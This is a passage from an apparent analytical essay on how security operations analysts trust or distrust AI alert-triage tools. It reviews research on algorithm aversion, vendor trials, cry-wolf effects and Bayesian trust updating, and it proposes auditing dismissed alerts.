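Some participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw their results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus in a later round. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was another person.

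In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% larger on the airline task, so choosing the human lowered participants' expected earnings. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

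The choice was clearly an error for participants who had seen both sets of results, and less clearly one for those who had seen only the model's. Someone who expects a model to miss by 10 points on average and finds that it misses by 23 should think less of the model. But the misses also show that the task is hard, so it is a mistake for that person not to lower their expectations of their own forecasts too.

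Participants in these experiments had to pick one forecaster for all the forecasts that counted, so their choice was more like switching off a product than overriding a single verdict. They also couldn't investigate, whereas an analyst who distrusts a detector can still look at the logs, which makes distrust much less harmful.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite tendency in laypeople. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then revised the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

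weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears 170, and changes their answer to 156 has moved 30% of the way toward the advice. In an experiment using this task, everyone received the same advice, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way toward the advice and the second group moved 30%. Participants also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting romantic attraction, though the preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

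These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. The people Logg and colleagues tested had not watched the algorithm fail, and people in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments were also more willing to use the model if they hadn't watched it perform. People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still give it too little weight. If an adviser is as accurate as you are and its errors are unrelated to yours, the best response is to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm slightly less than that.

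Irlenbusch reviews experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that people have neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. People may underuse a good system because it is opaque, because they want to keep control, or because they distrust the institution behind it. They may also rely on a poor one, sometimes to shift responsibility. His review is selective, and he treats the experiments as evidence about why people misjudge AI, not how often they do. A SOC manager therefore can't use the psychology literature to show that a particular team is irrational.

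### Reasons to refuse a better algorithm

Whether an algorithm is the better choice depends on the consequences of its mistakes. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. The same increase in error upset people more when it made a perfect forecast slightly wrong than when it made a bad forecast worse. They therefore chose the method that seemed most likely to give a near-perfect answer, even if it did worse on average. The more unpredictable the task, the less willing they were to use even the best possible algorithm.

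Preferring a person's judgment to that of a tool with a lower average error can be sensible. Suppose a responder needs to know which day an attacker first got in, so they can restore a server from a clean backup. A tool's estimate is always five days off. A colleague gets the exact day 30% of the time and is otherwise ten days off, for an average error of seven days. If only the exact day is useful, the colleague is the better choice. If the harm rises steadily with each day of error, the tool is better. An observer who compared only average errors would call choosing the colleague algorithm aversion in both cases.

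The argument applies less well to triage, where a malicious-or-benign verdict is right or wrong, with no near misses. But analysts might have other grounds for refusing the advice. Irlenbusch cites work by Hannon, Ciriello and Gal, who argue that resistance to AI can express a principled concern for agency or dignity. He also lists defensive rejection, blame shifting and excessive conformity as problems that arise when authority and responsibility are badly matched. An analyst who must answer for a decision may reasonably want to make it, but this can be a reason to change who answers for the decision rather than to tolerate worse decisions.

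### The same advice with an AI label

The forecasting experiments compared people with a model that outperformed them. Another kind of experiment keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 57 master's students with varied experience in security and machine learning. Each student read eight threat reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, for a total of 456 judgments. The researchers attributed each report's final recommendation to either a human expert or an AI algorithm.

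Students tended to disagree with the recommendation more when it carried the AI label. Those with more security expertise tended to agree with the recommendations, while experience with machine learning made no difference. Students saw the two sources as similarly biased, according to an equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close enough for the difference not to matter. Only disagreement with a recommendation affected how biased a student thought it was, whichever label it carried.

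In a label experiment, two groups read the same advice, but one is told that it came from a human and the other that it came from an AI. Wording, detail and accuracy are the same for both groups, so if one group disagrees more, the label must be responsible. But a reader who can't fully check a recommendation, and who believes that AI systems make more mistakes than the agency's experts, has a reason to trust it less when it is labeled as AI advice, and is wrong to do so only if that belief is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the label changed people's judgments, but not that either group judged badly.

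Students are useful subjects because they have no history with a particular product, so their reaction to the word "AI" is less affected by memories of a noisy detector. But student experiments can't show how strong the effect is among professionals, who have such memories, work through a queue and face consequences for missed attacks. Van Gerwen and colleagues suggest that the results are relevant to first-tier analysts but call for experiments with experienced professionals.

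Explanations may sway analysts more than accuracy does. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts about explanations of AI alerts. Participants were consistently willing to accept the AI's output, even when it was less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is the opposite of a blanket aversion to algorithms, but the findings are self-reported, and analysts may act differently when they have a queue of alerts to work through.

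Accepting a less accurate tool can still be rational if its explanations help the analyst find its mistakes. Suppose one tool is right on 90 of 100 alerts and gives no reasons, while another is right on 85 but lists its evidence. If the evidence lets the analyst correct 10 of the second tool's 15 mistakes without introducing new ones, together they get 95 right. If it only makes wrong verdicts more persuasive, they get 85. An explanation that seems relevant to the analyst could have either effect.

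### How accurate analysts are alone

Accusing analysts of algorithm aversion assumes that the algorithm outperforms them, so the charge depends on how well they do without it. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) measured this at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands in *'Give Me Structure'*. Ten first-tier analysts, interns from a university security program, each judged whether 80 network alerts were worth escalating. The alerts came from a pool of 200, including 22 from attacks the researchers had replayed into the SOC's sensors. A second-tier analyst labeled 50 of the 200, including all 22 from attacks, to provide the answer key.

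Five of the interns followed a written investigation process in which they checked, in order, whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, what the affected machine had been doing, and whether there was evidence of a successful attack. The other five worked as they normally would.

| | Without the process | With the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack alerts judged correctly | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
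| Other alerts judged correctly | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All alerts judged correctly | 82% | 92% |

Without the process, the interns dismissed a third of the attack alerts. Their results varied widely, with one catching 3 of 8 attack alerts and another catching 8 of 9. The comparison between the groups is not clean, because the researchers put the first five recruits in the group with the process and the next five in the group without it, instead of assigning them at random. But the left column is the relevant one for how accurate new analysts are alone.

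People face the base-rate problem too. The interns in the left column escalated 3 of 56 harmless alerts, or about 5%. If only 2% of the alerts in a real queue were attacks, about 80% of their escalations would be false alarms.

A later field study at what appears to be the same SOC suggests why accuracy varies. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had five first-tier analysts think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions or unstated knowledge without considering all the relevant evidence, and their process varied by analyst and type of alert.

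Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts, from junior to senior, on six real cases from their own SOC. Each analyst had half an hour, the usual tools and no AI. They got 60 of 72 classifications right (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. The two real threats were a machine contacting an attacker's control server, which 9 analysts recognized, and a malicious script, which 10 recognized.

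One answer in the study's answer key is doubtful. The study counts the fourth case, traffic from Windows checking its internet connection, as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls from 83% to 75%. When a study classifies the same alert both ways, it is hard to say whether an analyst who overrode a tool was wrong.

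The analysts also had to explain their decisions. Only 22 of the 57 explanations (39%) that accompanied correct verdicts gave the real cause. One analyst wrote that the action was prevented, so it was fine. Explanations were not reliably better when analysts were more confident or more experienced. This weakens the common defense of human judgment that a person, unlike a model, can give reasons for a decision. The time limit may explain some of the failures, but limited time is normal in triage.

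Neither study gave a model the same alerts. The closest available comparison is between the interns and the AI agent in *SIR-Bench*, using the earlier hypothetical queue of 1,000 alerts, 20 of them attacks. This only illustrates the method, because the interns and the agent were tested on different alerts.

| | Interns without the process | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks escalated, of 20 | 13 | 19 |
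| False alarms escalated, of 980 | 53 | 261 |
| Share of escalations that are real | 20% | 7% |

The agent finds about six more attacks and sends about 208 more false alarms to the next tier. At $25 each, the false alarms cost $5,200, or roughly $830 per extra attack found. If stopping an attack saves more than that, the agent is better, and an analyst who knows this but rejects its advice is showing algorithm aversion. If it saves less, the analyst is right to prefer human judgment, even though the agent catches far more attacks.

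The table can also show what analysts lose by discarding good advice. Suppose the agent escalates 280 alerts and an intern reviews them, dismissing a third of the real ones as before. If the intern's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the pair catches about 13 attacks. The intern now reads 280 alerts instead of 1,000 but catches no more attacks than they would alone, so the review loses all the extra attacks that the agent found.

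### Trials with and without AI help

Randomized trials measure more directly what analysts gain from a tool. The tools' vendors have funded or run most of these trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (2024), Microsoft's researchers Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave outside participants four tasks in a simulated security environment: summarizing an incident, analyzing a script, writing an incident report and choosing a response. Half of the participants could use Copilot for Security, Microsoft's language-model assistant.

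According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*, novice analysts with Security Copilot were 44% more accurate and 26% faster across all tasks. They were 73% more accurate at choosing how to fix the problem but only 11% more accurate on incident reports. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 security professionals, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, reports that both novices and professionals improved.

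Another Microsoft trial tested an AI agent that judges emails employees have reported as phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) found that analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate than the control group's. The agent's explanations and its ordering of the queue both contributed to the gain in efficiency. Analysts can benefit from a better order without believing any particular verdict, so part of the gain doesn't depend on trust.

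These percentages limit how accurate unaided people could have been. If accuracy means the share of correct answers and the gains are relative, the novices in the control group can't have scored above 69%, because a 44% gain would then put the aided group above 100%. In the phishing trial, the limit is 56%. Microsoft chose the tasks and the measures, and a harder task leaves more room for a tool to help, so these limits may not apply to an ordinary shift.

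The Cloud Security Alliance's (2025) study of 148 participants raises similar questions. Dropzone AI, the vendor whose tool the study tested, is a corporate member of the alliance and, according to its *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, commissioned the study. The alliance says that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work on two escalated alerts either with Dropzone's tool or manually.

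| | Manual | With Dropzone's tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud storage alert, correct | 68% | 97% |
| Cloud storage alert, average time | 105 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Failed-login alert, correct | 63% | 85% |
| Failed-login alert, average time | 78 minutes | 30 minutes |

The accuracy figures, from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), show that the advertised gains of 22% and 29% are in percentage points, although the alliance's announcement gives them in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains to 11 and 4 points. Those figures don't fit the alliance's headline claim, so the lower figures for the manual group are more likely to be right. If the groups were about the same size, gains of 22 and 29 points are too large to be due to chance.

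An answer was "correct" here if the analyst made the right decision about whether the alert needed further action. The study dealt with escalated alerts, in which a person has to validate a malicious finding. If both alerts did need action, someone who agreed with every alarm would have scored 100%, and the trial couldn't show whether analysts would reject the tool's advice when it was wrong. The alliance's announcement also doesn't give the tool's accuracy on its own, so it is unclear whether the 15% of aided analysts who got the login alert wrong had followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

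Aided and unaided analysts both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although the unaided analysts were wrong about a third of the time and the aided analysts much less often. The alliance takes the similar ratings as a sign that the gains came from real efficiency and not from overreliance on the tool, according to Virtualization Review. But the ratings also suggest that the unaided analysts didn't realize they were doing worse, and people in that position have little reason to accept help. They also wouldn't meet the definition of algorithm aversion until someone showed them the scores.

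The alliance also credits the tool with reducing fatigue. Between the first alert and the second, coverage of the expected investigation steps fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the aided group. But the second alert was a different problem and may have been harder, which could explain part of these drops.

Participants in the aided group also rated their attitude toward AI in security at 8.3 out of 10 before they started, so the study did not test skeptics. Afterward, 94% of them viewed it more positively, which shows that people who liked the idea also liked the product.

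In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) followed analysts who were skeptical at first. Two doctoral students spent six months in the SOC of a multinational company and worked with the staff to build language-model tools for finding the root cause of an incident, identifying the company's machines and writing database queries. The analysts came to use the tools regularly as the students revised them in response to complaints.

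Such skepticism looks more like a demand for evidence than aversion, since it faded as the tools improved. An analyst can also test a query by running it, but a verdict is harder to test. Hahn and colleagues also describe earlier work that gives analysts reason to be cautious. In one study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that a language model wrote without human help often left out critical details or got facts wrong. In another, analysts made little use of a tool that explained its model's output, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

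### A true alarm that people took for a false one

The 2023 attack on 3CX, a company that makes business phone software, is a well-known case of people dismissing a correct detection. Attackers planted malicious code in 3CX's desktop app, which then reached customers as an ordinary update with a valid digital signature. *SmoothOperator* (SentinelOne, 2023) dates a spike in SentinelOne's detections of the app to March 22. Customers raised the alerts on 3CX's support forum, where some took them for false positives, and 3CX's staff told them to contact SentinelOne. On March 29, CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the app. The next day, 3CX told customers to uninstall it.

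The people on record as dismissing the alerts were therefore customers on a forum and the maker of the software, so the case is weak evidence about analysts triaging alerts. It is also weak evidence about machine learning. SentinelOne calls its detections behavioral, meaning they responded to what the app did rather than to a known malicious file. Both rules and learned models can do this, and SentinelOne does not attribute the detections to a learned model in its account.

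It was not unreasonable to believe that the alerts were probably false, because security software does flag legitimate updates and this one came from a known supplier with a valid signature. Several customers reported the same alert, but this added little evidence that it was real, because they were all running the same detector on the same app.

Closing the alert because of that belief was harder to justify. If only 1 in 200 such alerts is real and a proper look at the app's network connections costs $150, checking is worthwhile if catching a real attack would prevent a loss of more than $30,000. An app that is on many employees' computers and lets an outsider in could easily cause that much damage. A customer who told the security software to ignore the app would have taken an even bigger risk, because the exception would also have silenced alerts about what the attackers did next.

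Whether the dismissals were algorithm aversion depends on how often people were right to dismiss similar alerts. People rarely remember the harmless updates that security software flagged, so the 3CX case may make detectors look more reliable than they are. A SOC could record every alert on a signed update and its eventual cause. After a year, it would know whether its analysts' dismissals had been more accurate than the detector's verdicts.

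## How false alarms and visible errors change reliance

Few teams keep a year's record of how each kind of alert turned out. Most analysts start with an expectation, perhaps from a vendor's claim or a colleague's remark, and revise it as they find that alerts are real or false. A few false alarms should lower a well-supported expectation less than one based on little evidence.

### How a careful analyst should learn

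Statisticians often represent an expectation like this with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers, a and b. These work like counts of earlier real alerts and false alarms, so the expected precision is a / (a + b). Each time the analyst checks an alert, a real attack adds 1 to a and a false alarm adds 1 to b.

Suppose two analysts both expect 80% of a detector's alerts to be real. One has only the vendor's word and gives it the weight of ten alerts, a Beta(8, 2) prior. The other has seen the detector work at a similar company and gives that experience the weight of 100 alerts, a Beta(80, 20) prior.

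| What the analyst sees next | Estimate from Beta(8, 2) | Estimate from Beta(80, 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% |
| One real attack | 82% | 80% |
| One false alarm | 73% | 79% |
| 20 alerts, 2 of them real | 33% | 68% |

After the same 20 alerts, one analyst's estimate has fallen by 47 points and the other's by 12, although both did the arithmetic correctly. A sharp loss of trust can therefore be justified if little evidence supported the original claim, as is often the case with vendors' claims.

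The analyst with the strong expectation may be the one making a mistake. If 80% of the alerts were real, the chance of two or fewer real ones among 20 would be about 3 in 100 billion. The other company's alerts must have come from a different situation, perhaps a network with many more attacks, so the analyst should have counted them as far fewer than 100 alerts.

The table also shows that one false alarm lowers the weaker estimate by 7 points, while one real attack raises it by only 2. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a similar imbalance in people, whose trust changes much more after automation failures than after successes. A failure should count for more when someone expects success, because it is more surprising, so this imbalance is not necessarily a bias. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models trust as a Beta distribution with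 separate weights for good and bad experiences. If the weights are equal, failures change trust more than successes when the expected success rate is above 50%, and less when it is below 50%. An analyst who expects 2% of alerts to be real should then react 49 times as strongly to a real alert as to a false one.

A bias would show up as a larger weight on bad experiences than on good ones. People may also differ in how their trust changes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted a model of this kind to people working with an automated threat detector and sorted them into three types by how their trust changed.

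The lower estimate matters mainly for drastic steps such as disconnecting a machine, as with a stale confidence score. The saving needed to justify a $25 check rises only from about $31 to about $75.

### Why people ignore alarms

People who have experienced many false alarms often respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

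Probability matching is a poor policy if the alarms all look alike. When 75% are true, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches by responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Identical alarms are equally likely to be true, so the best response is the same for all of them. This comparison doesn't apply to an analyst who has time for only a quarter of the queue, or to one who checks a sample to learn how many alerts are real, though both might appear to be matching.

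*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) examined how people respond to alarms they can check. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The system always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how common faults were, which gave the alarms a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

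In one experiment, participants could only act on an alarm or ignore it. When precision was 50% or less, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Another 16 acted on some of them, and three acted on nearly all. Both kinds of error carried the same point penalty, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever precision was below 50%.

In the next experiment, participants could check a flagged container in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, most participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. But when the researchers gave participants a third task to do at the same time, three of the 12 people in the group with 90% false alarms ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

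Participants who could inspect containers checked more than the scoring rules justified. At 10% precision, a check raised the expected score by 0.4 points, while eight seconds on the other task would have earned about one point, judging by how fast people worked in the earlier experiment. Participants seem to have treated a missed fault as worse than a false alarm, although the scoring rules didn't penalize it more. In a SOC, where a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm, the same habit would often be right.

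SOC analysts can usually check an alert, but they often work under the kind of load that brought the cry-wolf effect back. If load has the same effect in a SOC, a manager whose team ignores alerts will probably gain more by making checks quicker or reducing the team's other work than by arguing that the tool is accurate.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month field study in a university's SOC, where the researchers built a language-model assistant that collects the evidence for an alert and drafts a report. The assistant presented its evidence in the form an analyst would use, and later versions added screenshots of each lookup. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases in which they consulted it. The researchers concluded that accurate results weren't enough for adoption and that ease of verification mattered most. The analysts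 were volunteers, though, and reuse doesn't prove that the output was correct.

### Whether false alarms make analysts worse

False alarms might also impair analysts' ability to tell real alerts from false ones. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested this with 52 volunteers, recruited mostly from computing mailing lists and security courses at a US university, and analyzed the results of 51. Each participant judged 50 "impossible traveler" alarms and could consult a guide to typical travel times and other clues. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Participants were not told the share of false alarms or whether their answers were right.

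| | 50% false | 86% false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Mean precision of escalations | 80% | 42% |
| Mean share of true alarms escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Mean share of decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Median time on the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with 86% false alarms was much less precise and took 40% longer. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in the share of true alarms they escalated. Layman and Roden conclude that analysts would be considerably more accurate if only half of their alarms were false.

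But precision falls when attacks are rarer, so the 86% group's precision would have been lower even if both groups had judged equally well. The 50% group escalated 78% of true alarms, and its 80% precision implies that it escalated about 20% of false ones. At those rates, the 86% group would have made about 5.5 correct escalations and 8.4 mistaken ones, for a precision of 39%. The 50% group's 75% accuracy instead implies that it escalated 28% of false alarms, which would give the 86% group a precision of 31%.

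The 86% group actually had a median precision of 33% and a mean of 42%. The whole drop may therefore have occurred because true alarms were rare, without any decline in judgment. The two groups also made almost the same share of correct decisions, which would fit this explanation.

The extra time could have a similar cause. The 50% group spent 15.6 seconds on each alarm and the 86% group spent 21.4 seconds. If both groups took about 24 seconds to judge a false alarm and 8 seconds to judge a true one, the mix of alarms alone would produce this difference. Layman and Roden did not report separate times for true and false alarms, and they say that this needs more analysis.

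The experiment doesn't rule out some harm. The 86% group's escalation rate for true alarms was 9 percentage points lower on average, and with only seven true alarms per person, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Two other experiments found that people do miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, trained 38 people on ten sets of 25 network events. For 20 participants, 12% of the events were threats, and for the other 18, 52% were. After each set, participants learned how many of each kind of mistake they had made, but not on which events. Everyone then judged a final set in which 32% of the events were threats. In that set, participants who had trained with few threats caught 37% of the threats, and those trained with many caught 81%. Their false-alarm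 rates, 4% and 8% respectively, did not differ significantly.

In this task, an event was a threat if it came from a user outside the company and had an accompanying alert. Participants had to work out this rule. When they described their strategies, those who had seen many threats often mentioned the alert. Among those who had seen few, the alert was not one of the five most common clues, and they focused more on the word "malicious", an unreliable sign. They had seen too few threats to learn that the alerts were useful.

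Dutt and colleagues' result may come from how many threats each group saw in training, 30 in one and 130 in the other, rather than from how rare the threats were. If so, a new analyst could learn faster by studying a collection of past attacks than by spending months on a queue where 98% of alerts are false.

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (about 3, 15 or 60). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell increasingly fast as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that blocks most attacks leaves people worse at noticing the rest.

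The effect on SOC analysts depends on what the automation removes. A mail filter that blocks attacks makes them rarer among the emails that get through. A triage tool that closes false alarms makes attacks a larger share of the analysts' queue, which should make them easier to spot. But attacks are very rare among the alerts the tool closes, so anyone who reviews those alerts will find the attacks hard to spot.

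### When an early mistake sticks

With a Beta distribution, the order of the alerts doesn't affect the estimate. A tool that gets its first three alerts wrong and the next 17 right ends with the same estimate as one that makes its three mistakes at the end. Analysts who remain doubtful after such a run of correct alerts are giving the early mistakes too much weight, unless they have reason to think the early alerts were more typical.

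In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool whose recommendations were sometimes clean, sometimes borderline and sometimes deliberately misleading. Some participants came to accept the tool's recommendations faster and with less scrutiny. Others, who saw misleading recommendations early on, kept verifying the tool's output and often overrode it even after it had become more accurate. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations written in assertive language.

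This is weak evidence. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and some participants were not security professionals. Everyone reportedly saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have met misleading recommendations early. Perhaps everyone met them and only some noticed. If so, the participants who stayed skeptical may have been the more skilled ones, and the early mistakes may not have caused the difference.

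Lasting doubt may also be less irrational than it appears. Analysts who keep verifying a tool after it improves lose some time, but those who override its correct recommendations make wrong decisions. The paper reports both behaviors but doesn't give counts, so readers can't tell how much harm the doubt did.

### What experience leaves out

The Beta calculation assumes that the analyst learns whether each alert was real, but analysts in a SOC learn this only for the alerts they check. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts a month, of which 20 are real. An analyst checks the 50 that look worst and finds 15 attacks, then dismisses the rest, which contain the other five attacks.

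Suppose the detector's true precision is 20%. It appears to be 15% if the analyst counts dismissed alerts as false, and 30% if the analyst counts only the alerts they checked. An analyst who believes the 15% figure may check only 30 of the next month's 100 alerts, find 11 attacks, and conclude that precision has fallen to 11%, although the detector hasn't changed.

The analyst has also seen 35 of the detector's mistakes and none of their own five, so comparing the two records will lead them to overrate their own judgment. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants lost confidence in a model even when they could see both records, which a SOC analyst usually can't.

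People can learn a detector's reliability when they get complete feedback. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants first practiced on 100 containers and heard a buzzer after every wrong decision. Their estimates of how often the alarm system was right were usually close to the truth, except when precision was extremely high or low.

It is even harder to notice when a tool wrongly calls something harmless, which can make analysts trust it too much. In Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. The researchers gave each queue one harmless email that the agent called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless. Analysts who could see the verdicts misjudged the harmless email 54% of the time, versus 48% for a control group without the agent (not a significant difference). But they missed the malicious email 46% of the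 time, versus 17% for the control group.

The analysts had some reason to defer, because the researchers had told them that 95% of the agent's benign verdicts were correct. The actual product closes emails it judges benign without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that little is lost, since analysts would probably agree with the agent anyway. But more than half of the analysts who saw the agent's wrong benign verdict rejected it, and a team that never looks at closed emails can't catch such errors or learn how often the agent makes them. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails in the trial's original set of 93, but with so few malicious emails, its true recall could be as low as about 76%.

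Old experience can also mislead analysts if the vendor has since replaced the model. Suppose 10 of the old version's 200 alerts were real, and 6 of the new version's 20 have been so far. An analyst who pools all the alerts will expect about 7% of new ones to be real, while one who ignores the old version will expect 30%. The best estimate is probably in between, because the new model monitors the same network, with the same harmless activity. Counting each old alert as a tenth of a new one gives 17.5%.

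A language-model tool can behave differently even when its model stays the same. Analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study could edit the instructions that set the order of the assistant's work and when it should drop a line of inquiry, and they kept several named versions of them. Two analysts using the same assistant could therefore see different mistakes.

### Supplying the missing evidence

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the alerts that analysts dismissed. Suppose analysts investigate 200 of a month's 1,000 alerts and find 30 real attacks. The team then fully investigates a random sample of 80 of the 800 dismissed alerts and finds two attacks. That suggests about 20 attacks among all 800, so the detector's precision is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Counting every dismissed alert as false would have given an estimate of 3%, and using only the investigated alerts would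 have given 15%.

At $25 a check, the audit costs $2,000 a month. One month's result is imprecise. Two attacks in a sample of 80 are consistent with about 2 to 70 among the 800, which puts precision between roughly 3% and 10%. If the results stayed the same for six months, the range for precision would narrow to about 4% to 6.5%.

The sample of dismissed alerts has to be random. If a supervisor picks the ones that look suspicious, the audit may catch more attacks, but the team can't use the result to estimate how many it missed. The reviewers also shouldn't see the original verdict, given how often Bono's analysts accepted a wrong one.

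Reviewers will also miss some attacks, especially because attacks are rare among dismissed alerts. A team can measure this by mixing in alerts from known or simulated attacks and counting how many the reviewers recognize. If they recognize only two-thirds, as Kersten and colleagues' interns did without a written process, the estimate in the example rises from 20 attacks to 30. The added alerts also give reviewers the practice that Dutt and colleagues' low-threat group lacked.

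A new tool has no record to audit, so a SOC can run it for a while before letting it influence decisions. The tool labels every alert, but analysts don't see its labels until they have decided. The team then investigates the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since the tool and the analyst may have made the same mistake. The trial has to be long if attacks are rare. If 2% of alerts are real, 1,000 alerts will include about 20 attacks, and a tool that catches 18 of them might have a true recall anywhere from 68% to 99%.

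Banstola and colleagues introduced their assistant similarly, though analysts could see its output. Two doctoral students worked as first-tier analysts and used the assistant on their own tickets until they were comfortable relying on it. They then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months. The assistant could look things up but could not change anything in the SOC's systems, so a mistaken run could only waste an investigation. A team could learn about the assistant's mistakes this way with little risk, but analysts who see the output before deciding can't provide an independent check of its accuracy.

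Managers seem to want this kind of evidence. Infosecurity Magazine reports a 2026 survey of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a security startup. To trust AI agents to act with more autonomy, 57% said they would need proven accuracy in their own environment over time, and 53% said they would need a full record of every action and the data behind it.

A precision log for each detector would supply much of the evidence on accuracy. Each entry needs the alert's final cause, along with the detector and its version so that old mistakes don't count against a new model. It also needs to show whether the alert came from normal triage or a random audit, so that the team can correct for the alerts that nobody checked. Alerts whose cause nobody established need their own category, because counting them as false would recreate the bias that the audits are meant to remove.

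Showing analysts the log could backfire. Many of Manzey and colleagues' participants knew that an alarm was probably false and sensibly ignored it when they couldn't check. A busy analyst who sees "4 of the last 200 alerts were real" may also ignore alerts, with worse results. The display should therefore include the losses that the real alerts helped prevent. If two of the four were account takeovers that would have cost $10,000 each, the team prevented $20,000 in losses by spending $5,000 on 200 checks.

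## How experience changes reliance

Two analysts who read the same log of a detector's past alerts may still rely on it differently. One may recognize the kinds of alert it gets wrong, while the other only thinks they can. A manager deciding whose doubts to take seriously will probably listen to whoever has the most experience, but whether that is wise depends on the kind of experience.

### Three kinds of experience

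Analysts who work in security for years learn what attacks look like and which logs to check. Those who spend time on a particular network learn what is normal there, such as which server runs backups at 2 a.m. and which administrators use odd scripts. Those who become familiar with a tool, or with machine learning in general, learn what the scores mean and where the errors cluster.

People can have one of these kinds of experience without the others. An analyst with 12 years in the field who changed employers last week can recognize many attacks but won't know about the backup server. A colleague two years into a first job may know every backup on the network but have seen few real intrusions. The veteran probably remains confident after the move, though knowing the old network helps little on the new one. Researchers mostly count years because they are easy to ask about, so their results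 may not apply to the other two kinds.

### Better judgment and more confidence

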